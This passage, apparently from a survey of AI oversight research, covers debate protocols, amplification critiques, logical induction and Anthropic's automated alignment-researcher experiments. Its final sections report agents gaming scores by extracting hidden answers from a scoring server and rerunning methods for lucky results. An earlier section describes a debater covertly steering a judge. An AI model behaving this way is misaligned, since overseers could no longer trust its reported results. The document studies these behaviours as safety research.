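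Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims seven. Alice has to divide the count between the two halves of the range, and says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then claims two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the first claim. Alice claims one prime in 9 and 10 and another in 11 and 12. Bob challenges the claim about 9 and 10, and Alice has to say which of them is prime. If Alice says 9, the judge divides it by 3 and Bob wins. For all the numbers up to 2²⁰⁰, the same method takes 200 challenges and one test of whether a number is prime.

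Bob could make the right challenges only if he knew the true counts. The theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, but the fastest counting method Irving and colleagues cite would need about 10³⁰ steps for numbers up to 2²⁰⁰. They call the result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. If the debaters' computing power is limited, a dishonest Alice might build an argument whose flaw Bob cannot find in time. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

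### Human judgement as an oracle

Shamir's theorem on interactive proofs also reaches all of PSPACE, with one prover instead of two debaters, but his method needs an exact mathematical description of what the judge is checking, and nobody can write one for human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore treats human judgement as an oracle, which answers one small question at a time and whose inner workings cannot be inspected. Shamir's theorem does not hold in general for computations that consult an oracle, but two competing debaters can still get a correct verdict with very few consultations.

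Doubly efficient debate limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater must be able to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge does far less work, and in the basic version the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the size of the task.

In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of a computation, including steps that consult the oracle. Bob names one step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks it using only the earlier entries it depends on. If Alice's answer is false, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by running the computation once. In a computation with a million steps, each honest debater runs through them about once, while the judge checks only one step.

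In exchange for this efficiency, the protocol covers only work that people could have checked in full, given enough time. The 2018 theorem also covers computations with exponentially many steps, which nobody could read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the method to tasks where Alice must first come up with a plan and a justification for it, but the limit on the honest side's work applies only once the plan is available, and finding the plan might be the hard part of a research project.

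The debaters also consult the oracle, but during training they do so by predicting what people would say, so only the judge's consultations use human time. The theory assumes that these predictions are very accurate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that proofs of this kind treat human judgements as defining what is correct. If most people hold the same mistaken view on a small question, that view counts as true, and an honest debater has to argue from it.

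### Cross-examination

The protocol in which Bob points to one step uses cross-examination, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in late 2019 and describe in *Writeup*. It lets a debater or the judge question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with one another. With language models, developers can create such a copy by running the same model again without the earlier messages.

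Cross-examination prevents a debater from changing the meaning of a claim halfway through. Suppose Alice argues that a bridge design is both strong and cheap, but means a heavy version when Bob asks about strength and a light one when he asks about cost. Bob can ask a fresh copy of Alice how much steel the design uses. That copy has no information about which objection Bob is preparing, so it cannot pick the convenient figure. Bob then shows the answer to the judge.

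It also lets Alice commit to an argument too long for anyone to read, since each copy has to answer questions about one part of the argument consistently with the rest. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have certificates that may be exponentially long.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) used the technique in *Debate is efficient with your time* to work out how much of a debate the judge must read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of a million gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names a faulty one. The judge reads about 20 bits to identify Bob's gate, then three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. In general, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates. Alice can also carry out the judge's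 own calculation and leave Bob to point out a mistake in it, so for any PSPACE question the judge must read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length.

These figures are a poor guide to how long a person would need, because a single bit may depend on a difficult judgement. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge whose procedure everyone knows. The researchers leave open what happens when the judge is a person or a language model, whose procedure the debaters cannot inspect.

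### When judgements are uncertain

People often disagree about a small question, so a realistic oracle gives each answer with some probability. Irving and colleagues had found no general way to handle this randomness. If every step of a long process is partly random, a dishonest Alice can choose a slightly lucky outcome each time. Each outcome looks plausible, but together they lead to a conclusion the process would almost never reach if run honestly. The doubly-efficient protocol prevents this by having both debaters supply the randomness.

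Alice claims that a procedure which consults people along the way would end in a yes at least two times out of three. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that this step comes out as a yes, given the steps so far.
2. Each debater gets a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of its opponent. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.83 and 0.46 give 0.29.
3. If the result is no larger than Alice's stated probability, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
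4. Bob either lets the debate continue or stops it and challenges the stated probability.

The combined number is random as long as one side chooses at random, so Alice cannot choose outcomes that favor her. If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks people the question at that step many times. Alice wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the stated probability. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last step gives the verdict.

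Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a researcher who wants a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan excludes any study with a clear flaw in its methods. Alice leaves one out and says three-quarters of people would find such a flaw in it. Bob disagrees and stops the debate, so human raters examine that study. They don't have to read the other studies or check the statistics.

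The number of raters depends on how sensitive the procedure is to small errors in the individual probabilities. The Lipschitz condition sets a limit, K, on this sensitivity. If no individual probability changes by more than a given small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. A procedure that picks one of 1,000 judgements at random and follows it has a K of 1. A procedure that needs 1,000 independent judgements to all be yes can be far more sensitive. If each is yes with probability 0.999, all of them are yes 37% of the time, but at 0.998 this falls to 14%. A change of 0.001 in each probability changes the result by about 0.23, so K is at least 230.

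To keep the final answer reliable, Alice's probabilities must be accurate to within roughly 1/K. Estimating a probability that accurately takes on the order of K² human judgements. The judge samples only the step that Bob challenged, so for a given K the total does not grow with the length of the procedure. In the worst case, however, K itself grows in proportion to the number of steps T, and the method saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T.

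An honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under this protocol. Running it 101 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of a wrong result to about 2%. But the constants in the proof are very large. Even when K is 1, the published version has the judge collect about 20 million samples after a challenge. So the theorem shows how the work grows with the task, but nobody could run the protocol as written with people.

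The judge has to tolerate small errors in Alice's probabilities, and Alice can exploit this. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that she can shift her stated probabilities slightly to give the judge information about an unrelated matter, with little effect on her chance of winning. Each shift conveys very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The judge may then reach the correct verdict while Alice influences what the judge believes about something else. Holland and colleagues propose having Bob also look for biases that persist over many rounds, which makes such influence harder but doesn't rule it out.

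### Arguments that survive a few errors

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues, including Brown-Cohen, present a protocol that works even if Bob cannot tell which of Alice's subclaims are false. Alice divides a claim into subclaims and states whether each one is true. A rule that everyone accepted in advance, such as a majority vote, turns those answers into an answer to the main claim. If Bob shows that overturning the result would take too few errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random and the process repeats. At the last level, a person judges a single small claim.

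Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them meet both conditions. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so Alice has lied about at least 17. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of finding a lie. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers meet both conditions, one lie is enough to change the result, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as one in 50. The protocol would let Bob reject that argument as too sensitive.

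Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the result has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ. In the example with 66 papers, Bob gives each a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If Bob picks subclaims in proportion to their weights, the chance of hitting an error is at least 1/ρ. Over d levels, the chance of following Alice's lies all the way down to a question a person can judge is at least 1/ρᵈ.

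When each claim splits into 99 subclaims, three levels deep, checking everything would require examining 970,299 small claims. If ρ is at most 4, a single run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, and 300 runs have a more than 99% chance. Each run needs at most one human judgement.

The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed in 2025. It guarantees correct results for every individual question that has a suitable breakdown, rather than on average over a distribution of questions. Each side also has one honest strategy that works against any opponent, whereas in the earlier protocol Bob's winning strategy could depend on how Alice chose to cheat. Li and colleagues expect this change to make training more stable.

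They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement and observe the answers. If a checker makes far fewer than ρᵈ queries, some set of errors would overturn the result and the checker would probably miss them. A protocol that handles more sensitive arguments would therefore need information about how human judgement works, or some other extra assumption. Li and colleagues cite work by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi that needs only one prover in some cases, such as when the final answer stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's replies are wrong.

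The limit excludes many arguments that people consider good. If a conclusion needs all 1,000 of its premises to be true, one false premise overturns it, so ρ is 1,000 and the method is no better than checking every premise. Mathematical proofs often have this form. Li and colleagues think it is reasonable to distrust such an argument when each premise depends on fuzzy human judgement. But an honest Alice would lose if her conclusion was correct and she had only a fragile argument for it.

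### How debate differs from amplification

Debate and amplification both break a question into a tree of smaller ones. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can decide by playing games of polynomial length or, equivalently, by recursion of polynomial depth. Debate corresponds to the games and amplification to the recursion, so in theory they can answer the same questions, though they differ in how much of the tree they examine.

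In the transit example from the previous section, the busway costs $660 million in total and the tram $840 million. Suppose Alice dishonestly adds $300 million to the busway's construction cost to make the tram look cheaper. Bob disputes the total and then the construction estimate, and the judge examines only that estimate. In amplification, the answer would depend on the work of all seven members of the tree. In a tree of depth 99, it would depend on about 10³⁰ members, but a debate would pass through only 100.

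A single branch is good evidence about the whole tree only if the opponent chose it well. If Bob overlooks the false estimate, nobody else will examine it. Amplification has a similar weakness, because it depends on a person asking the right subquestions. But Bob learns where to look by trying to win, and may find a weak point that no person would have asked about. Irving and colleagues consider this an advantage when there are too many possible subquestions for a person to choose among. With 1,000 holiday destinations, Alice can name one and Bob can name a better one if it exists, so two moves are enough. An amplification tree that compares two places at a time needs ten levels.

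Amplification provides feedback on every step, whereas a debate usually produces one verdict on the whole exchange. Developers could narrow this difference by training an amplified system to choose subquestions that expose inconsistencies, or by training debaters on human-written examples. Both schemes also rely on similar assumptions about people. Debate requires that refuting a lie be easier than telling it, and amplification requires that a person be able to ask questions that expose the lie.

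### Market making

In 2020, Evan Hubinger proposed a variant called AI safety via market making. One model predicts what a person will believe about a question at the end of the process. A second model, the adversary, shows the person arguments and earns a reward for changing the first model's prediction. Suppose an argument from the adversary lowers the person's predicted final confidence in a claim from 70% to 40%. If that argument was misleading, the adversary can earn a further reward by pointing out the flaw, which moves the prediction back up. The process stops when no argument changes the prediction much, and the person's final belief becomes the first model's training target.

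The adversary doesn't have a side to defend, so it has an incentive to correct its own misleading arguments. If training succeeds, the first model learns to anticipate the arguments and gives the settled prediction at the start. As in debate, the answer is only as good as the person's belief after hearing the strongest arguments the adversary can find.

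## The view that a theory of reasoning must come first

Amplification and debate are both meant to make a powerful system safe by having people judge small steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this leaves out the hard part, which is understanding what makes reasoning good and how that quality carries over from the parts to the whole. In his view, people cannot certify that a large reasoning process is safe until they understand this.

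Yudkowsky argued against amplification in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), which prints Christiano's replies between its paragraphs. His general complaint was that he could not find one version of the scheme that worked as a whole, because each answer Christiano gave to one problem seemed to make another worse. Christiano agreed that the problems were real but did not see why solving them should be about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, which he took to be Yudkowsky's view.

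### How exact a copy has to be

Yudkowsky was most interested in amplification's idea of imitating people. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be exactly as trustworthy as the original, whereas a system trained to win that person's approval might not be trustworthy at all. But he thought that copying someone exactly is usually harder than outperforming them. A Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, is easier to build than one that plays so much like him that a scholar could not tell the difference. A person is far cleverer than a pocket calculator but cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A machine that could copy a person perfectly would need every human ability on top of its own, so it would probably be cleverer than anyone alive. Developers would therefore need a dangerously capable system before they could use the method meant to make such systems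 safe.

A less capable machine could make a rougher copy, but whether that copy can be trusted depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would trust a copy of Christiano that was five IQ points duller and otherwise the same, but he would not trust one merely because people could not tell it from Christiano, since it might differ in ways they cannot detect. Small differences in output can also have large effects. Changing one character in a 10,000-character program leaves 99.99% of the text the same, but it may turn a "less than" into a "greater than". The copies also have to remain well-meaning as members of an organisation unlike any that people have ever worked in.

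Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said that he had never relied on it. He wanted to train imperfect copies that make plenty of mistakes but never start pursuing a harmful goal. The rest of the scheme would have to make up for their incompetence. The overseer must therefore be able to tell an ordinary mistake from the work of a system that is pursuing a harmful goal.

### Behaviour nobody asked for

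Yudkowsky doubted that an overseer could do this. Suppose developers train a system to write a program that solves Rubik's Cube. They can easily test the program by running it on a thousand scrambled cubes and counting the moves. But the program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. The developers have no comparable test for whether the program does anything besides solve the cube, because the list of other things it might be doing is endless.

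Yudkowsky called this the "X-and-only-X" problem, where X is the behaviour that training rewards. It gives careless developers an advantage, since they can reward X and accept whatever comes with it. He thought that such difficulties could plausibly add two years to developing a safe system. An approximate imitation of a person would not avoid the problem, but a perfect one would, because its output would have only the properties of the person's output.

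Christiano described the mechanism slightly differently. Training selects only for X, he said, but the system it produces may pursue something else, Y, and its actions then serve both. He proposed two responses. A more capable overseer, with access to the weaker system's internal workings, would detect when an action had been chosen for a harmful side effect. Developers would also search for situations in which the system was likely to behave badly, or learn enough about its workings to show why it would not. He called both problems hard and said that a proof that either was impossible to solve would largely convince him his approach was doomed. His later work on universality and heuristic arguments addresses the same two problems.

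The reply answers the objection only if the overseer can recognise a harmful purpose inside a system that nobody designed by hand. Still, it means the overseer has to look for a hidden purpose in the program that wrote the cube solver, which may be easier than looking for every possible side effect in the solver itself.

### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Yudkowsky's most basic objection concerns the group of assistants. He starts with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows only English sits in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used it to argue that following rules is not the same as understanding, but Yudkowsky concludes that the room as a whole may understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. In that case the person has no influence over what the room says, and could not even ask for a favourite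 dish if the messages were restaurant orders.

Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass messages to one another without anyone seeing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He argued that a person's good intentions affect only what that person understands, so if the group understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions do not affect it.

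As a test case, Yudkowsky asked how a group whose members start the day knowing arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error without computing every second derivative. The only way he could see was for the members to carry out, step by step, a larger program that did the thinking for them. None of them could then tell whether the program was using its discovery for good or ill. If the program was searching for answers that the members would approve of, he expected it to find ways of manipulating them.

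This worry has a technical basis. Systems that pass messages and follow instructions easily become able to run any computer program, even when nobody intended it. An attacker could then hide a program inside a question, and the members would run it through a series of steps that each looked harmless. Meta-execution makes it harder to trick a single member, but each member sees only a fragment, so nobody is in a position to notice what the fragments do together.

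Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned parts must be aligned. He said that systems become dangerous because some process inside them is optimising for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one, and repeat. He granted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search, and that the scheme would then still have its original problem. He saw his disagreement with Yudkowsky as being about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and proposed to settle it with experiments on simple tasks where the two expected different results.

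In later exchanges Christiano stressed that he had been stating a goal, not claiming to have reached it. He also gave a rough test of which failures his method should prevent, counting a problem as separate if a trustworthy person in the system's position would also face it. This test makes the task more manageable, but it leaves open how a member who sees one message can recognise a harmful search spread over a million messages.

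### Why start with theory

The two men drew opposite conclusions from these difficulties. Christiano thought that most of them would also affect anyone who started from abstract theory, so working on the theory first mainly postponed the hard questions. He preferred to work on the philosophical problems within a concrete scheme. He thought that starting from theory could avoid the difficulties if developers gave up large-scale machine learning, but he considered that a very serious handicap.

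MIRI's researchers thought nobody could yet state the goal properly. Nate Soares, who led the institute for much of this period, illustrated this in 2015 with the history of computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer of unlimited power could play perfect chess by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. No machine could run this procedure, but it gave engineers something to approximate in a practical program, and 47 years later Deep Blue beat the world champion. Soares argued that safe AI had no such description, so even with unlimited computing power nobody would have known what program to write.

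If that is right, an inspector has no standard for judging a reasoner. A long record of correct answers shows that the system did well on questions people could check. To trust it on questions they can't check, people need some reason to think the same method will keep working. MIRI's researchers expected that reason to come from a theory of what the method is and why it works.

*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022) reproduces an exchange in which Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, discuss how to judge a theory of reasoning before it has produced a safe machine. Newton's theory of gravity led astronomers to Neptune, a planet nobody had identified. Probability theory has no comparable success, and Yudkowsky thinks it is a mistake to ask for one, just as it would be a mistake to expect calculus to discover a planet. The test for calculus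 is whether the planets' movements fit the way Newton used it, and the corresponding test for a theory of reasoning is how closely real systems resemble the abstraction.

Ngo replied that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was well defined. Yudkowsky's argument relied on "consequentialist" reasoning, roughly the kind that forecasts the effects of a plan and looks for ways around obstacles. Ngo compared it to the financier George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which Ngo considered too vague to predict anything reliably. He asked for advance predictions because they help to distinguish a precise concept from a suggestive metaphor. This is a fair challenge to Yudkowsky's informal arguments about how powerful systems will behave, but it has less force against MIRI's mathematical results, which are exact. The harder question about those results, which Yudkowsky himself raised, is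 whether any system that developers train comes close to the mathematics.

### Logical induction

The best-known of those results concerns how to reason about mathematics without enough time to prove everything. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner has already drawn every logical conclusion from what it accepts. A statement that follows from its axioms must have a probability of 1, even if the shortest proof would take a billion years to find. So the theory doesn't cover a reasoner that has to judge a claim now and may only find a proof later. An overseer assessing a long calculation is in that position, and so is a system deciding whether to trust another system.

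Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues addressed the problem in *Logical Induction* (2016) by imagining a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price can serve as a probability. Each day the market sets prices, and a separate process adds to a list of proved theorems. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares each day. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to compute its trade on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

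A trader's holdings have a value under each assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses under these assignments never exceed some fixed amount while its possible winnings grow without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader can exploit it.

Suppose a simple program generates an endless series of provable statements, and the market prices each new one at 60 cents. A trader can buy one share, wait until the proof arrives, collect $1 and then buy a share in the latest statement. It never has more than 60 cents at risk. After 1,000 proofs it has made $400, and it can go on forever. This cannot happen in a market that meets the criterion, so prices for new statements in the series must approach $1, which amounts to near certainty that they are true, before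 anyone has proved them.

Other results follow in the same way. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in very distant digits of π, the prices of successive statements that such a digit is 7 must approach 10 cents. The price of any single statement settles over time, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. Roughly speaking, the market also comes to treat its own future prices as reliable. MIRI cared about this property because a system that improves itself, or builds a successor, has to rely on conclusions it has not yet worked out.

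Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion. It combines the possible traders into one, limiting what each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the combined trader can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but like Shannon's chess procedure, it shows that a precisely stated ideal is achievable in principle.

The guarantees are asymptotic, meaning they describe what happens eventually but not when. The criterion allows a trader to make any finite profit from the market, but not an unlimited one. If someone replaced the market's prices for the first billion days with nonsense, the market would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can win only a finite amount in that time.

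No general timetable could fix this, because no program can calculate, for every statement, a day after which its price stays within 25 cents of its final value. With such a program, one could wait until that day and call the statement true if its price was above 50 cents. This procedure would always finish, and it would never call a provable statement false or a disprovable one true. Logicians have shown that no such procedure exists for any consistent set of axioms rich enough to cover ordinary arithmetic.

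This is a serious gap for a worst-case guarantee, since a catastrophic decision may come early. The criterion also concerns only the accuracy of beliefs, so a system could use a logical inductor's well-calibrated probabilities to pursue a harmful goal.

### Safety as a limit on regret

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who worked with MIRI, has tried to bring both timing and goals into the theory. Her learning-theoretic agenda, first published in 2018, states safety as a limit on regret. If π is the agent's way of choosing actions and μ is the world it is in, then

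regret(π, μ) = (the value that the best possible policy would achieve in μ) − (the value that π achieves in μ).

A regret bound is a proof that this gap stays below a stated size in every world of a given class. Christiano's bound for low-stakes decisions is one example. Unlike the guarantees of logical induction, such a bound can show how soon the agent will do well.

Irreversible mistakes are a problem for any agent that learns by trial and error. Suppose an agent has to press one of two indistinguishable buttons, one of which destroys everything of value. If it presses the left button with probability p, its chance of disaster is p when the left button is the fatal one and 1 − p when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is 50% or more, so no strategy has low regret in both cases.

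Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by letting the agent delegate some decisions to an adviser. In the example, the agent lets a person who knows the machine press a button, sees which button is safe, and presses that one from then on. The theorem assumes that the adviser never makes an irrecoverable mistake and has at least some small chance of choosing the best action. Under those conditions, the agent's regret becomes small as the period it plans for gets longer, and it consults the adviser on only a small share of its decisions.

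This is nearer to a worst-case guarantee than anything in logical induction, because it covers disasters the agent could not recover from. But the proof applies to worlds with a finite number of states and actions, and it requires the true world to be among a finite list of hypotheses the agent starts with. A large neural network dealing with people and companies is well outside those conditions. Kosoy and Alexander Appel later developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that can describe only part of the world. Such an agent considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the policy that does best when each policy is judged under the distribution least favourable to it.

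The adviser in the 2019 theorem has much the same role as the person in amplification. Someone still has to recognise which actions are irreversible, because a formal theory does not supply that knowledge. Someone also has to define what people value, because regret is measured against that definition. The theory makes these assumptions explicit, so that a critic can see which one fails.

### Yudkowsky and Irving in 2026

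By 2024 MIRI no longer expected the theory to arrive in time, and it saw the lack of a theory as a reason to stop building systems too powerful to control. In January it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before someone built such a system.

Yudkowsky debated Irving for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns stating beliefs they suspected the other would reject, and showed how strongly they disagreed by how high they held a hand. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, the problem of aligning systems much more capable than people, was more or less beyond the reach of today's institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They then discussed how Irving's new organisation,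 Resolution, was supposed to make a difference, before spending much of the session on scalable oversight.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-wrote, lists three things needed besides debate to get the training signal right: a guarantee that training explores widely enough, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. All three are open problems, and progress on at least the first two would need new theory as well as experiments.

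Resolution, which had raised $160 million within its first couple of months and was approaching 30 staff, also planned to rely on theory. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* describes the plan as combining automated alignment research with deep theoretical understanding. So Irving and Yudkowsky differ less over whether theory matters than over whether people can safely use AI systems to produce it.

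Yudkowsky had rejected that idea years earlier. In his exchanges with Shah, he argues that a system able to do alignment research better than people is dangerous because of how powerful that work is, whatever method the system uses. He compares asking for a safely weak system that can do it to asking for "nonwet water". He also argues that having people carry out the system's plans would not help much. If a plan involves megabytes of instructions for machines that place trillions of atoms, nobody can check what all the instructions are for.

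Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, replies that partial measures can raise the level of ability at which a system becomes deadly. For example, if people have to carry out a system's plan themselves, the plan can cause a catastrophe only if it is complicated enough to hide its result from them. Shah also expects AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb towards real planning, whereas he takes Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. If Shah is right, there may be a period when AI systems can help develop theory and people can still check their work. Mathematical theory suits this because a proof can be easier to check than to find, but someone still has to judge whether the theorem describes the system developers have built.

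Christiano has become more pessimistic about existing methods without adopting MIRI's programme. According to his interviewer's summary in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while their abilities are growing rapidly. Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), says that Christiano's Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely. In its work on heuristic arguments, the center tries to explain particular trained networks, whereas logical induction describes an ideal reasoner that would take too much computation to run.

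## The view that testing and correction can replace guarantees

Many researchers at the large AI companies are proceeding without a theory of reasoning. They expect each generation of models to be only somewhat more capable than the last, so that people can find and fix its failures, then use the fixed model to help with the next one. Jan Leike, who earlier proposed recursive reward modelling at DeepMind, has pursued this plan at two companies. In 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher".

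Leike now leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that he doesn't think anyone is ready to align systems cleverer than people. He considers it "much easier" to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust more than themselves to do it well. He also thinks models across the industry become more aligned with each version, though he conceded in January 2026 that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models weren't really superhuman.

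The plan depends on failures appearing while people can still repair them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes designing tests around particular threats, running them throughout training and deployment, and extending them as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which a model trained for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access and concluded that the episode supported gradual deployment.

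Testing and correction is reasonable when stakes are low in Christiano's sense, because retraining can correct the model before the damage adds up. But a repair may remove only the symptom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, argues that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that patching one symptom after another leaves them "sitting on a time bomb". Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that good behaviour in limited assistant roles is very little evidence about more capable models that work independently.

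Someone can hold this view and still want to use amplification or debate. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, suggests using automated researchers to test and improve scalable oversight. Two Anthropic studies show how far such researchers had progressed by 2026.

### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model helps to train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a system that outperforms them. The aim is for the strong model to learn from its teacher without copying the teacher's mistakes. Researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

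share recovered = (score after weak teaching − teacher's score) / (score after training on correct answers − teacher's score).

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. A share of 0.23 then means a score of 64.6%, and a share of 0.97 means 79.4%.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher about an eighth the size of its student. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy started from a vague suggestion, such as giving some training examples more weight, then devised its own methods, ran experiments and shared the results on a forum.

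The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the score each time, so the 0.97 partly reflects fitting to the test. Results on other tasks are better evidence. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

The researchers also tested a single method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It gained half a point, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78. It uses the strong model's own preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and on production data those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they elicited the preferences badly.

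Some agents found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one ignored the teacher after noticing that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

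Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and calls it "unusually well-suited to automation". It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no such measure, but the experiment did not test this.

### Repairing ten measurable failures

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, built an agent that reduces known safety failures such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten failures that public tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy and leaks of private information.

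For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to devise training methods for a small open model. Each method trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The score combined three to five tests, and a method scored zero unless it improved on every test. The copies were not allowed to train the model on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers kept one further test hidden from them.

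Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For each of the ten failures, the best method also improved results on the hidden test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods, and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference.

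Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and revise. The agents' figure is also biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods were measured with random errors that had a standard deviation of about three points, the highest score would on average be about eight points too high. The comparison also depends on which human figure is used. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human proposals 20% on average, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human one.

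The repairs may also have harmed the models' other abilities. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training. This is the closest the study comes to a model supervising its successor. But the 65% comes from the same automated audit whose score Sonnet 5 was optimising. The audit was a more independent check in the main experiments, where the agents never trained against it.

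A monitoring model flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models' reasoning may not reveal their intentions.

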